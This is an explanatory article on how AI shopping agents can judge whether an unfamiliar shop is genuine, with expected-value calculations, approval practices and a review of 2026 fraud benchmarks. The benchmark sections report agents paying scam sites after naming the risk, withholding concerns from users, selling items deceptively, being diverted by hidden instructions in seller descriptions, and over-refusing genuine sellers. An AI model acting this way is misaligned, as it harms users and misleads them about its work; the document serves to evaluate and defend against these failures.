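At 83.3 per cent, the agent could buy now, walk away, or run the match first. A check is worth something only if its result could change what the agent does. The match passes 90 per cent of genuine shops and 15 per cent of fake ones, so there are three cases to consider:

- The shop is genuine and passes, with a probability of 0.833 × 0.9 = 0.75.
- The shop is fake and passes, with a probability of 0.167 × 0.15 = 0.025.
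- The shop fails, with a probability of 0.225. The chance that it is genuine is then 37 per cent, so the agent refuses.

When a payment is irreversible, an agent that skipped the match would refuse and gain nothing. If it runs the match and buys only after a pass, it gains an average of 0.75 × $40 − 0.025 × $400 = $20, so the match is worth up to $20.

If paying by card, the agent would have bought even without the match, for an average gain of 0.833 × $40 − 0.167 × $100 = $16.67. The match raises this to 0.75 × $40 − 0.025 × $100 = $27.50, so it is worth about $10.80. The match is worth less here because the card already limits the loss.

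These values depend on how many fake shops pass. If 60 per cent did, a pass would raise the estimate only to 88.2 per cent. That is still too low for an irreversible payment, so the match would be worth nothing before one, though it would be worth $3.33 before a card payment.

If the agent would otherwise buy, even a perfect check can save at most the average loss to fake shops, (1 − *p*)*L*. If it would otherwise refuse, the check can recover at most the average gain from genuine shops, *pG*. After a successful match, a further check before a card payment is worth at most $3.23, so a telephone call that takes $5 worth of time isn't worth making.

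This leads to a stopping rule:

1. Find the best action on the present evidence and its average result.
2. For each remaining check, list the possible results and the best action after each one.
3. Calculate how much the check improves the average result, then subtract its cost. This includes fees, the user's wait and the chance that the offer ends in the meantime.
4. Run the check with the largest positive balance, update the estimate and start again. Stop when no check has a positive balance.

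Suppose, for example, that Google's blocklist contained 18.4 per cent of fake shops, the share of phishing pages that Lee and colleagues found on it, and no genuine ones. Checking the list before a card payment would be worth about $3.07 and costs almost nothing, so the agent should do it. The check would be worthless on its own before an irreversible payment, because a clean result would raise the estimated chance that the shop is genuine only to about 86 per cent, and the agent would refuse whether or not the shop was on the list.

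The rule's weakness is that it considers only one check at a time. The threshold for an irreversible payment is odds of 10 to 1, and the reviews alone give 5 to 1. Two independent checks that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would raise them to 7.5 to 1 and then 11.25 to 1. But an agent following the rule would run neither, because neither could justify the payment alone. When no single check is worth running, the agent should also consider pairs of checks that take little time or money.

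### Losses that an average hides

The formula treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $10,000 as equal to a certain loss of $100, but the first is worse for the many people who couldn't afford to lose $10,000. A common way to allow for this is to measure each outcome by the logarithm of the money the person has left, so that losing half their money counts as equally bad for rich and poor people.

Suppose the user would have $500 left after buying from the familiar retailer. If the unfamiliar shop delivers, they have $540. If it cheats them and they recover nothing, they have $100. The agent should then pay irreversibly only if

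*p* ln(540/500) + (1 − *p*) ln(100/500) > 0

This raises the threshold from 90.9 to 95.4 per cent. For a user with $10,000 left it would be 91.1 per cent, so the adjustment makes little difference. The card threshold for the poorer user rises from 71.4 to 83.9 per cent, because one claim in four fails and they then lose $400. At 83.3 per cent, just below that threshold, the agent should no longer buy even by card.

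Other losses are hard to express in dollars. If the shop asks for a passport scan "to verify the card" and the agent sends it, no card issuer can take the scan back, and a thief might use it for years. The agent can avoid most of this risk by sending only what the purchase needs, such as a delivery address and a single-use card number.

The formula also counts only the user's own gains and losses. A counterfeit espresso machine with bad wiring could start a fire in a block of flats, and a dishonest programmer could leak the records of the user's customers. A user may accept a risk to their own $400 but can't accept these risks on behalf of their neighbours or customers.

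Finally, one mistake can affect many users at once. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same company's agent for this machine, and it sends all of them to the unfamiliar shop. At 96.8 per cent, each purchase looks good, but they all depend on the same shop, so they succeed or fail together. The users either save $400,000 between them or, if they paid irreversibly, lose $4 million. The chance to steal that much also gives fraudsters a reason to study this particular agent, which makes 96.8 per cent too optimistic. The operator could limit the possible loss to $8,000 by allowing only 20 orders from a new shop until the first machines arrive.

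### Fixed rules or judgement

One response is to replace the formula in such cases with rules, such as "never send a shop a passport scan". *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, generally favours judgement over rules, but it says rules make most sense when mistakes would be very harmful, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when having no firm commitment would encourage manipulation.

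The passport scan meets all three conditions. The harm can last for years, and the agent can't estimate it well. A fraudster who knows that the agent weighs reasons will also supply convincing ones, perhaps a new anti-fraud regulation or a previous customer's stolen card. An agent with a fixed rule doesn't have to judge whether the story is true. A rule is also easier to audit, since anyone can see whether the agent sent the scan.

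Rules can fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. A rule against sharing identity documents would block a car hire firm that may have a good reason to ask for a driving licence. A rule against paying any company less than six months old would exclude every honest newcomer, however well it did on the other checks. Fraudsters can also learn a rule and stay just inside it. If an agent asks its user about any charge above $300, a fraudster can split a $400 charge into two of $200.

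Fixed rules seem right for the few losses that nobody can reverse or put a price on, provided the user or operator can grant an exception. The formula works better for an ordinary $400 card purchase. As with credential checks, ordinary code should enforce the fixed rules.

### What the user's request authorises

A risk that is worth taking on the user's behalf can still be one the user never agreed to. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a particular espresso machine under $450 presumably wants a new one that works, so buying a refurbished one for $400 would be too literal, and buying a better model for $449 would be too liberal.

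The $450 is a limit on the price of the machine. Suppose the checkout asks for payment to a personal account in the name of J. Marsh. The user agreed to buy from a shop, not to send money to a private person. There may be an innocent explanation, since many sole traders use personal accounts. That could make the agent more confident that the shop is genuine, but it would still need the user's approval to pay that account.

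The same is true if the shop takes the $400 and then demands a $35 "release fee". The total of $435 would be below the $450 limit, but the fee buys nothing the user asked for. However, the agent can accept a delivery charge that the shop displays before payment if the total stays under the limit, because most people think of delivery as part of the price.

OpenAI expects its agents to fill in details that a request leaves open while carefully controlling their effects on the world. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that under a new section on context in the Model Spec, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's constitution, past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. An agent may infer from earlier purchases that its user prefers to pay by card, but it should not infer from one approved transfer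 to a sole trader that the user has approved another.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's comparison of the new version with the previous one, quotes a passage that supports this limit. The model may help users reflect on a choice, but it must not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. Even if the agent is 99 per cent sure the user would approve the payment to J. Marsh, it doesn't yet have that approval.

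If the user approves, the agent should explain any remaining doubts and then normally go ahead, because the money is the user's to risk. The user's approval doesn't cover risks to other people.

### When to ask, and how

The agent should ask the user when an offer goes beyond what the user requested, when a payment or disclosure is serious and irreversible, or when the decision depends on something only the user knows. For example, the user may know whether they have bought from a shop before, or whether losing $400 would leave them short of rent. "Do you trust this shop?" is a poor question because the user usually knows less than the agent about whether the shop is genuine.

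An agent can make its question useful by naming the exact payee and amount, explaining what could go wrong, separating what it has confirmed from what it hasn't, and offering an alternative. It might write: "Alder Coffee wants $400 by transfer to the personal account of J. Marsh. Nobody has confirmed that J. Marsh owns the shop, and you probably couldn't get the money back. The usual retailer has the same machine for $440 by card. Should I buy it there instead?"

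The agent should take these facts from its own checks and never paste in the shop's description of the payment, because the shop could describe the same transfer to J. Marsh as "secure settlement via our finance partner."

An approval should cover one payment, to one payee, for a limited time. If the shop changes the account number an hour later, the agent has to ask again. The agent should also keep a record of what the user saw and what it then paid, in case of a dispute. If the user doesn't reply, the agent should not pay, even if a timer on the shop's page shows the offer ending in ten minutes, because the user would lose at most the $40 saving.

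Users answer less carefully when an agent asks them about everything. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a month and four of them are bad (these figures are invented). If it asks about all 100, the user soon starts approving them without reading and catches only one of the four. If it asks about the ten riskiest, which include three of the bad ones, the user may read each question properly and catch all three.

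Shape of AI, a collection of design patterns for AI products, recommends strong confirmation for actions that are irreversible or have a large impact. For routine actions, it suggests a light check or a confirmation afterwards, to avoid "prompt fatigue". The agent can buy the espresso machine without asking and report the purchase afterwards if the shop passes the match, the terms fit the request and the payment is by card.

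Companies that run many agents face the same problem on a larger scale. Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene. A manager who has to approve 2,000 payments a day has about 14 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. At that rate, the company would be better protected by capping payments to each new payee and carefully reviewing a few payments.

### The cost of refusing honest newcomers

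Refusing also has a cost, which is easy to overlook because people don't complain about money they failed to save. Askell and Carlsmith write that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", and the figures for the espresso shop support this.

Suppose one user buys by card from each of 1,000 well-reviewed shops, of which 833 are genuine. An agent that refuses every unfamiliar shop prevents $16,667 in fraud losses, but its users give up $33,333 in savings. An agent that refuses only the shops that fail the match turns away about 142 fake shops and 83 genuine ones, which prevents about $14,170 in losses and gives up about $3,330 in savings. The second policy is clearly better for users, although more than a third of the shops it refuses are genuine. Those genuine shops also lose sales, which this calculation leaves out because it counts only users' gains and losses.

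An agent that required excellent reviews would reject half of the genuine shops in the example, including every newcomer, and needlessly give up the savings they offer. The table shows that buying by card from a shop without excellent reviews is still worth $7.69 on average when the match is unavailable. If such a shop passes the match, its chance of being genuine rises to 95.2 per cent, and even an irreversible payment is worth making.

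A first purchase can also be worth more than the money it saves, because it shows whether the shop delivers. At an 83.3 per cent chance of delivery, an irreversible payment loses $33.33 on average. But suppose an office will need three more machines, and assume that a shop that delivers the first would deliver those too. The later savings would be worth $100 on average, enough to justify the trial. That assumption is generous, since a patient cheat would also deliver the first machine, so the agent should use the card for the later orders if it can.

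When the agent refuses, it should tell the user which check failed and what would change its decision. "The payee's name doesn't match the company" gives an honest shop something to correct, while "This shop may be unsafe" does not. The vaguer warning may also be unfair if the only problem was that the user's bank doesn't offer the check.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both have written guidance on several of these questions. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution recommend fairly similar behaviour towards unknown counterparties, although Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

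Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to treat instructions in emails, web pages and search results as information, not commands. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of unreliable websites and of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. When senders claim more authority than they have shown, Claude should be more cautious about requests to relax its behaviour than about requests to be more careful. A shopping agent can apply the same distinction to instructions on a shop's page. Running an extra payee check does little harm, but skipping the check could cost the user $400.

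In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave quoted text, images and tool outputs no authority by default. Mowshowitz found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the version of 29 October 2026, which also lists third-party manipulation as one of three main sources of risk. An August update had clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

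Rules about authority solve only part of the problem. A claim such as "Authorised dealer since 2019" contains no instruction, so an agent could follow both documents and still believe it without checking.

Anthropic asks Claude to be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, but Claude doesn't have to follow their instructions. It can treat them with suspicion once they are clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent. In a purchase, waiting for such signs is too late, because a fraudster's agent will be polite until the money arrives. Claude can stay courteous and still insist on escrow. Anthropic also expects Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests.

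Mowshowitz reports that the new Model Spec bars a model from getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. An agent that is not allowed to pay private accounts, for example, could not hire a second agent to pay J. Marsh on its behalf.

The two companies differ more over irreversible actions. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if somebody asks it to. It also considers unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks overcautious. OpenAI used to treat controlling side effects as a root-level principle, which no user or developer could override. Since October it has been a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he mentions an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

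For a shopping agent, this probably means a user can tell it to stop reporting routine purchases. An operator that wants confirmation before every irreversible payment should enforce it in the payment software rather than rely on a default that a user can switch off just by asking.

OpenAI added a firm rule that a model must treat its side effects as real even if the task appears to be a simulation or a test. A cloned espresso shop with odd prices and invented staff may look much like a test environment, and an agent that mistook it for one might pay carelessly with real money. Mowshowitz thinks the rule should cover all the effects of an action. His wording would be safer, because the payment itself is a direct effect rather than a side effect.

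Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith admit something similar about Claude. It can also be hard for outsiders to check whether a model follows its document. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3 Codex, an earlier coding model. The report discussed how to prevent data destruction but did not clearly evaluate whether the model stayed within an agreed scope or paused for approval when it should.

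### After the payment

After paying, the agent should schedule one check for the promised delivery date and another for the deadline for filing a card claim, because an agent that runs only when given a task will otherwise miss both dates. A single-use card number should expire as soon as the payment clears.

When the parcel arrives, the agent should ask the user whether the machine is the right one and works. If nothing has come by the promised date, the agent can contact the shop, but it should set a date for filing a claim and keep to it. If the machine turns up after the refund, the agent should tell the user and the card issuer, so that an honest but slow shop gets paid.

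The agent should then record the outcome beside the probability it gave before the purchase. Of 100 purchases given a 96.8 per cent chance of success, about three should fail. If ten fail, the estimates are probably too high. The agent should also record refusals and unanswered questions, with the reasons for them, since these may reveal a check that keeps rejecting honest shops.

Feedback helps other buyers, but it appears under the user's name, so the agent needs permission to post it. It should wait until the user has tried the machine, write one review, and include details others can check, such as the model and how many days delivery took. If the shop offers $50 for five stars or for deleting a complaint, the agent should tell the user about the offer and leave the facts in the review unchanged.

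## Testing whether an agent does this well

A model that can recognise fraud may still pay a fraudster when completing a purchase. *ScamFerret* (2025) reports 97 per cent accuracy for a system that only had to classify websites as scams or legitimate. Agents do much worse in tests where they shop for a user, so an operator needs to measure how its own agent spends money.

### ScamWorld

The most thorough test so far is *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published in November. Scam sites disappear quickly, and an agent tested on a live one might send money to criminals, so the researchers built copies. They collected 88,009 addresses that people had reported as scams, recovered 9,152 complete pages, and rebuilt 363 of the sites to run on their own computers. They built 53 legitimate sites in the same way. The scams include fake shops, investment schemes, rentals and job offers, in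 26 languages.

In each test, the agent starts on the site with an ordinary request, such as buying a course. Many frauds become visible only after payment, so the researchers made sure every scam site showed a warning sign before the last step. One rental site, for example, asked for a deposit to a private person and stated that it would not count towards the rent. About half the original sites already had such a sign, at least in part, and the researchers added one to the rest.

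The site logs whether the agent took the last step, such as paying or submitting a password. An agent that did so counts as deceived, whatever it told the user. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the same models to browse each site and classify it as legitimate or a scam.

| Model | Deceived by scam sites | Completed the task on legitimate sites | Recognised scam sites when asked | Called legitimate sites scams when asked |
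|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

The agents were deceived in 492 of the 2,262 runs on scam sites, or 22 per cent. When asked directly, they recognised 97 per cent of the scam sites, including 95 per cent of those that had deceived them.

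Of the 363 sites, 186 deceived no model and 13 deceived all six. The hardest sites looked like ordinary shops or services asking for an ordinary payment, as the espresso shop does. When the seller had nothing to deliver, agents paid in 31 per cent of runs.

Most of the six models are their makers' smaller, cheaper versions, so stronger ones may do better. The warning signs also made the test easier than spotting some real frauds. The director who planned to close his shop would have shown none on his website. No people took the test, so it can't show whether users would be safer shopping for themselves. *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents* (2026) compares agents with people, but on manipulative page designs rather than fraud. Those designs led agents to a bad outcome in over 70 per cent of tasks, compared with 31 per cent for people.

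### Payments and passwords

ScamWorld's agents went ahead in 28 per cent of the scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2 per cent of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. After voicing a concern, agents still paid in 328 of 1,433 runs, but gave away sensitive details in only 3 of 360.

Other tests suggest that passwords are less safe than this. In *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026), the user gives the agent a web address and asks it to sign in to a named service. Half the addresses are genuine and half are phishing sites. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most careful model in ScamWorld, gave account details to half of the phishing sites, Claude Opus 4.8 to 31 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 to 20 per cent.

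The request probably explains much of the difference. An agent told to sign in at a particular address may assume that the user has already checked it. Ahmed and colleagues also define a leak strictly, so that it includes sending a password to the service's correct address over an unencrypted connection. Opus 4.8 did this in 29 of 32 cases. Without those cases, its leak rate would be about 23 per cent.

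Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, found still higher rates when they tested four older models on 91 fake sites. Agents given no guidance about privacy submitted critical details, such as a social security number, in 73 per cent of sessions. An operator therefore can't assume that a rate from one test applies to a different kind of request.

### Why agents go ahead after spotting a risk

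In 220 of the 492 ScamWorld runs where the agent was deceived (45 per cent), it named a specific risk before it took the last step. One agent noted that a site wanted 200 roubles to release a 100-rouble bonus, then paid the fee. In Roy and colleagues' test, Llama 4 Scout submitted a social security number and card details, then told the user, "I strongly suspect that this website is a scam."

Noticing a risk makes agents safer, but it is a poor safeguard. With the strongest safety prompt in Roy and colleagues' test, agents still submitted critical details in 36 per cent of the sessions in which they had called the site suspicious, compared with about 66 per cent of the other sessions.

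The ScamWorld data give little support to the idea that agents are deceived because they think the money isn't real. Telling three of the models that their payments were real and irreversible reduced how often they were deceived by only one percentage point. Agents stopped in 77 runs where they had previously paid, but paid in 61 where they had previously stopped. Some agents speculated that they were in a test, but excluding those runs changed no model's deception rate by more than eight percentage points.

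Of the 354 deceived agents that expressed any concern, 317 cited the user's request as their reason for going ahead, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. The espresso agent would make the same mistake about the scope of a request if it paid J. Marsh. But agents that stopped often cited the same kind of request as their reason for stopping. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern and made opposite decisions. An agent's stated reason may also be a justification for a choice it had already made.

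The simpler and best-supported explanation is that agents often don't check whether a site is a fraud unless something prompts them to. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each request, warning that the agent might meet scam sites and should check before paying or giving out information. Deception fell by 24 points, almost to zero, for the three models they tested. The warning worked whether or not the agent had named a risk the first time. The models evidently had enough knowledge to stop and needed only a general reminder to use it.

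The 97 per cent recognition figure also overstates how well agents understood the scams. When asked about a scam site, agents nearly always pointed to something fake, such as invented reviews, but identified how the fraud worked in only a third to a half of cases. An agent that thinks a site looks shabby but considers an $8 activation fee normal may well pay it.

Agents also rarely investigate. After the warning sign appeared, deceived agents took a median of two actions before the last step, and only 13 of the 492 opened a page such as the terms or contact details. Two models had permission to consult other websites, but neither did so in 100 runs. An operator that wants its agent to compare domains or look up a company should therefore have its software run those checks automatically.

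### Which warnings help

ScamWorld's one-sentence warning also lowered task completion on legitimate sites by three percentage points. More forceful warnings can lower it much further. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' tests, agents sorted an inbox. When the user sounded cautious, the five commercial models leaked details in at most 3 per cent of phishing cases, but they completed no more than 4 per cent of the genuine tasks.

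Giving the agent something specific to check worked better. Ahmed and colleagues supplied the service's official domain and told agents to compare it with the address they had been given. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 72 to 22 per cent, and its completion rate for genuine sign-ins rose by 23 percentage points. Five of the seven models improved on both measures.

Longer instructions can also help. 1Password, which makes a password manager, reports that a 1,200-word security guide cut critical failures from 65 to 2 in its test. 1Password wrote both the guide and the test, so the guide may work less well against frauds it doesn't describe.

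### Fake awards and first offers

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested older models in a simulated market. Agents acting for customers looked for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents, and paid for one of the offers. The researchers then edited some businesses' descriptions to include false claims, such as restaurant awards, many satisfied customers, and rumours of food poisoning at competitors, or hidden instructions to choose that business.

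Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although a fake emergency notice about the competitors had some effect on Gemini. Hidden instructions often diverted every payment by GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Fake awards and reviews also led the two small models to pay the dishonest businesses more.

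Agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never chose the third. This bias favours a fraudster whose software can answer instantly over an honest contractor who may need to check a calendar. An operator can reduce this advantage by making the agent wait until a fixed time before it compares the offers.

### Altered checkouts

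A genuine-looking shop can also change the order at the last moment. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) gave five models 45 shopping tasks and altered the pages as the agents worked. In one version, the checkout total was 20 per cent too high for the listed prices. In another, the basket contained an item nobody had asked for.

Every agent that reached the altered page went ahead, in both versions, when given only a brief warning that sites might not be trustworthy. The researchers then gave the agents detailed rules, including one to check the total and stop if it was wrong, but agents still accepted the wrong total in 75 to 100 per cent of cases. GPT-5.1 missed every wrong total at first, and began to detect them only when the researchers raised the increase to 50 per cent or more.

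The rules did help with unwanted items, which agents then accepted in only 11 to 27 per cent of cases. But GPT-5.1 completed 9 per cent of those tasks, down from 53 per cent.

A general warning seems to help when the agent can recognise the problem by looking, but not when the agent has to do a sum that it keeps skipping. Ordinary code can do the sum instead, and should check that the total equals the price plus delivery and tax before every payment, even when the total is within the user's limit. Otherwise, an espresso machine listed at $400 could cost $440 at the checkout without breaching the user's $450 limit.

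### Tests of stronger models

Nobody seems to have published a test of how the strongest models available in December 2026 handle fraudulent shops. The closest results come from slightly older models or from different tasks.

*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37 per cent of 6,156 shopping runs, and that only Claude Opus never did. This is an encouraging result for Opus, but on an easy test. Opus 4.8 still gave account details to nearly a third of the phishing sites in Ahmed and colleagues' tests.

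*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had models run an online store for a simulated year, and some of the suppliers were frauds. Its figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | Spent with fraudulent suppliers | Fraudulent orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥689,100 | 44.2 | 282.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥80,300 | 11.0 | 221.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ¥400 | 0.2 | 74.4 |

Of these three models, GPT-5.6 Sol lost the most to fraud but still finished the year with the most assets. A capable agent can evidently make enough good deals to hide a serious weakness. Opus 4.8 lost far more than the earlier Opus 4.7, although its results varied so much that one bad run could account for most of the difference. An operator shouldn't assume that a new version is safer.

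A low fraud rate means little unless the agent also completes genuine purchases, because an agent that can't get through a checkout will rarely pay a fraudster. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that agents tested by Visa failed nearly half the time on ordinary purchases.

### Whether agents deal honestly themselves

The other side's agent may also be dishonest, even if its owner isn't. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market with 100 agents that buy and sell for their users. The researchers ran it for 30 days, then gave five models control of the same 20 agents for another week. In one version, the agents had ordinary instructions to list only items they owned and describe them truthfully. In another, they also had sales targets and deadlines. In a third, they had orders to exploit other traders.

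Even with ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise one item to several buyers. Attempts rose from 71 to 107 when the agents had targets and deadlines, although nobody had told them to cheat. Some of these attempts may have been poor bookkeeping, though the result for the buyer is the same. The market didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so each agent had to keep track of its own promises.

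When the tested sellers had ordinary instructions, 15 per cent of their deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than promised. The rate rose to 33 per cent when they were ordered to exploit others. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 14 to 55 per cent, while the newer GPT-5.5's rose only from 13 to 16 per cent.

Ordering agents to cheat raised average earnings from $20 to $33 a week per agent. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the earnings, assuming that buyers who inspected an item would find any problem and refuse to buy. Under that assumption, agents told to be honest earned $17.65 and agents told to cheat earned $18.18, so inspection would have removed nearly all the extra profit from cheating. This result supports paying only after delivery when the agent can arrange it.

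### A test procedure for operators

An operator can borrow the best features of these tests to build one for its own agent:

1. Create pairs of sellers that differ only in what makes one of them fake. Alder Coffee and its clone, for example, should have the same photographs and price. Otherwise, an agent may pass by rejecting ugly pages. Pairs can also correct false conclusions. In Roy and colleagues' data, subtle scams seemed more dangerous than blatant ones, but among matched pairs the difference reversed and was small enough to be chance.
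2. Include honest sellers that look suspicious, such as a shop that opened twelve days ago or a sole trader with a personal bank account.
3. Put some of the evidence somewhere other than the seller's page. The test needs its own company register, dealer list and payee check, and some fakes should look perfect until the agent consults them.
4. Test the whole product, with its usual instructions, tools and payment software. The requests should not mention fraud unless real users' requests do.
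5. Take the results from the payment log and the forms that the agent submitted. An agent's messages are a poor substitute. In 164 of ScamWorld's 220 deceived runs with a named risk, the concern appeared in the agent's private reasoning but in none of its messages.
6. Count both errors: fake sellers that the agent paid and genuine ones that it refused. Record questions to the user separately, because a question costs less than a refusal.
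7. Check what the agent does after it rejects a fake. In another of Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the user had a real task to complete and the agent could find the genuine site in its records. Agents avoided the fake and signed in at the genuine site in at most 28 per cent of cases. Opus 4.8 never leaked anything in this test, but never completed the task either. A good shopping agent would reject the clone and then buy from Alder Coffee or the familiar retailer.
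8. Build new fakes regularly from recent reports, and keep them private. Developers may train later models on published tests, and fraudsters change their methods. The operator should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools.

Roy and colleagues' results show why the second error needs its own measure. Their agents leaked nothing on ten sites that asked for the same details for legitimate reasons, but an agent that refused to fill in any form would also have leaked nothing.

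A test also needs enough genuine sellers. If an agent buys from all 53 genuine sellers in a test, its true rate of refusing genuine sellers could still be as high as about 5.5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would require a test with about 300 genuine sellers and no refusals.

### What the two errors cost

The two error rates are hard to compare until the operator converts them into money. Let *f* be the share of purchases that involve a fake seller, *d* the share of fakes that deceive the agent, and *r* the share of genuine sellers that it refuses. As before, *L* is the average loss to a fake and *G* the gain from a genuine seller. The average cost of the agent's mistakes is then

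*cost per purchase* = *f* *d* *L* + (1 − *f*) *r* *G*

Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 purchases and 1 per cent of the sellers are fake. If 11 per cent of the fakes deceive it (the lowest rate in ScamWorld) and it refuses 3 per cent of the genuine sellers, it pays 11 of the 100 fakes and turns away 297 of the 9,900 genuine sellers.

With the espresso machine's figures, the 11 frauds cost $4,400 if the payments are irreversible, or $1,100 by card. Each mistaken refusal costs the user the $40 saving, for a total of $11,880. The refusals therefore cost more in total, even though one fraud costs ten times as much as one refusal when the payment is irreversible.

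The balance changes if fakes are more common. If 20 per cent of the sellers are fake, as in the earlier estimate for unfamiliar shops, the same agent pays 220 fakes and refuses 240 genuine sellers. With irreversible payments, the frauds now cost $88,000, while the refusals cost $9,600.

The same calculation shows when ScamWorld's one-sentence warning is worth using. It reduced *d* by 24 points and raised *r* by about 3, so it saves money when

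0.24 *f* *L* > 0.03 (1 − *f*) *G*

For the espresso machine, this is true when more than 1.2 per cent of sellers are fake, assuming payments are irreversible. For card payments, the threshold is 4.8 per cent. These thresholds are rough because the three-point increase comes from only five failures in 159 legitimate tasks. The true increase could easily be from 1 to 7 points, which would put the threshold for irreversible payments between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent.

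It is also uncertain how often shopping agents meet fakes. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study by the firm Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 4 per cent of Gemini's answers, 8 per cent of ChatGPT's and 15 per cent of Perplexity's. These sites included sellers of knock-offs as well as sites impersonating real shops. A site that appears in an answer may also never get an order. But in most of the answers that showed a risky site, the chatbot recommended it, and in only 9 per cent did it warn the shopper away.

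An operator can estimate *f* from its purchase records, separately for familiar and unfamiliar sellers. It will probably find the warning worth adding when the agent is about to pay a shop it found through an advertisement, but not when the agent is reordering coffee beans from the user's usual roaster.
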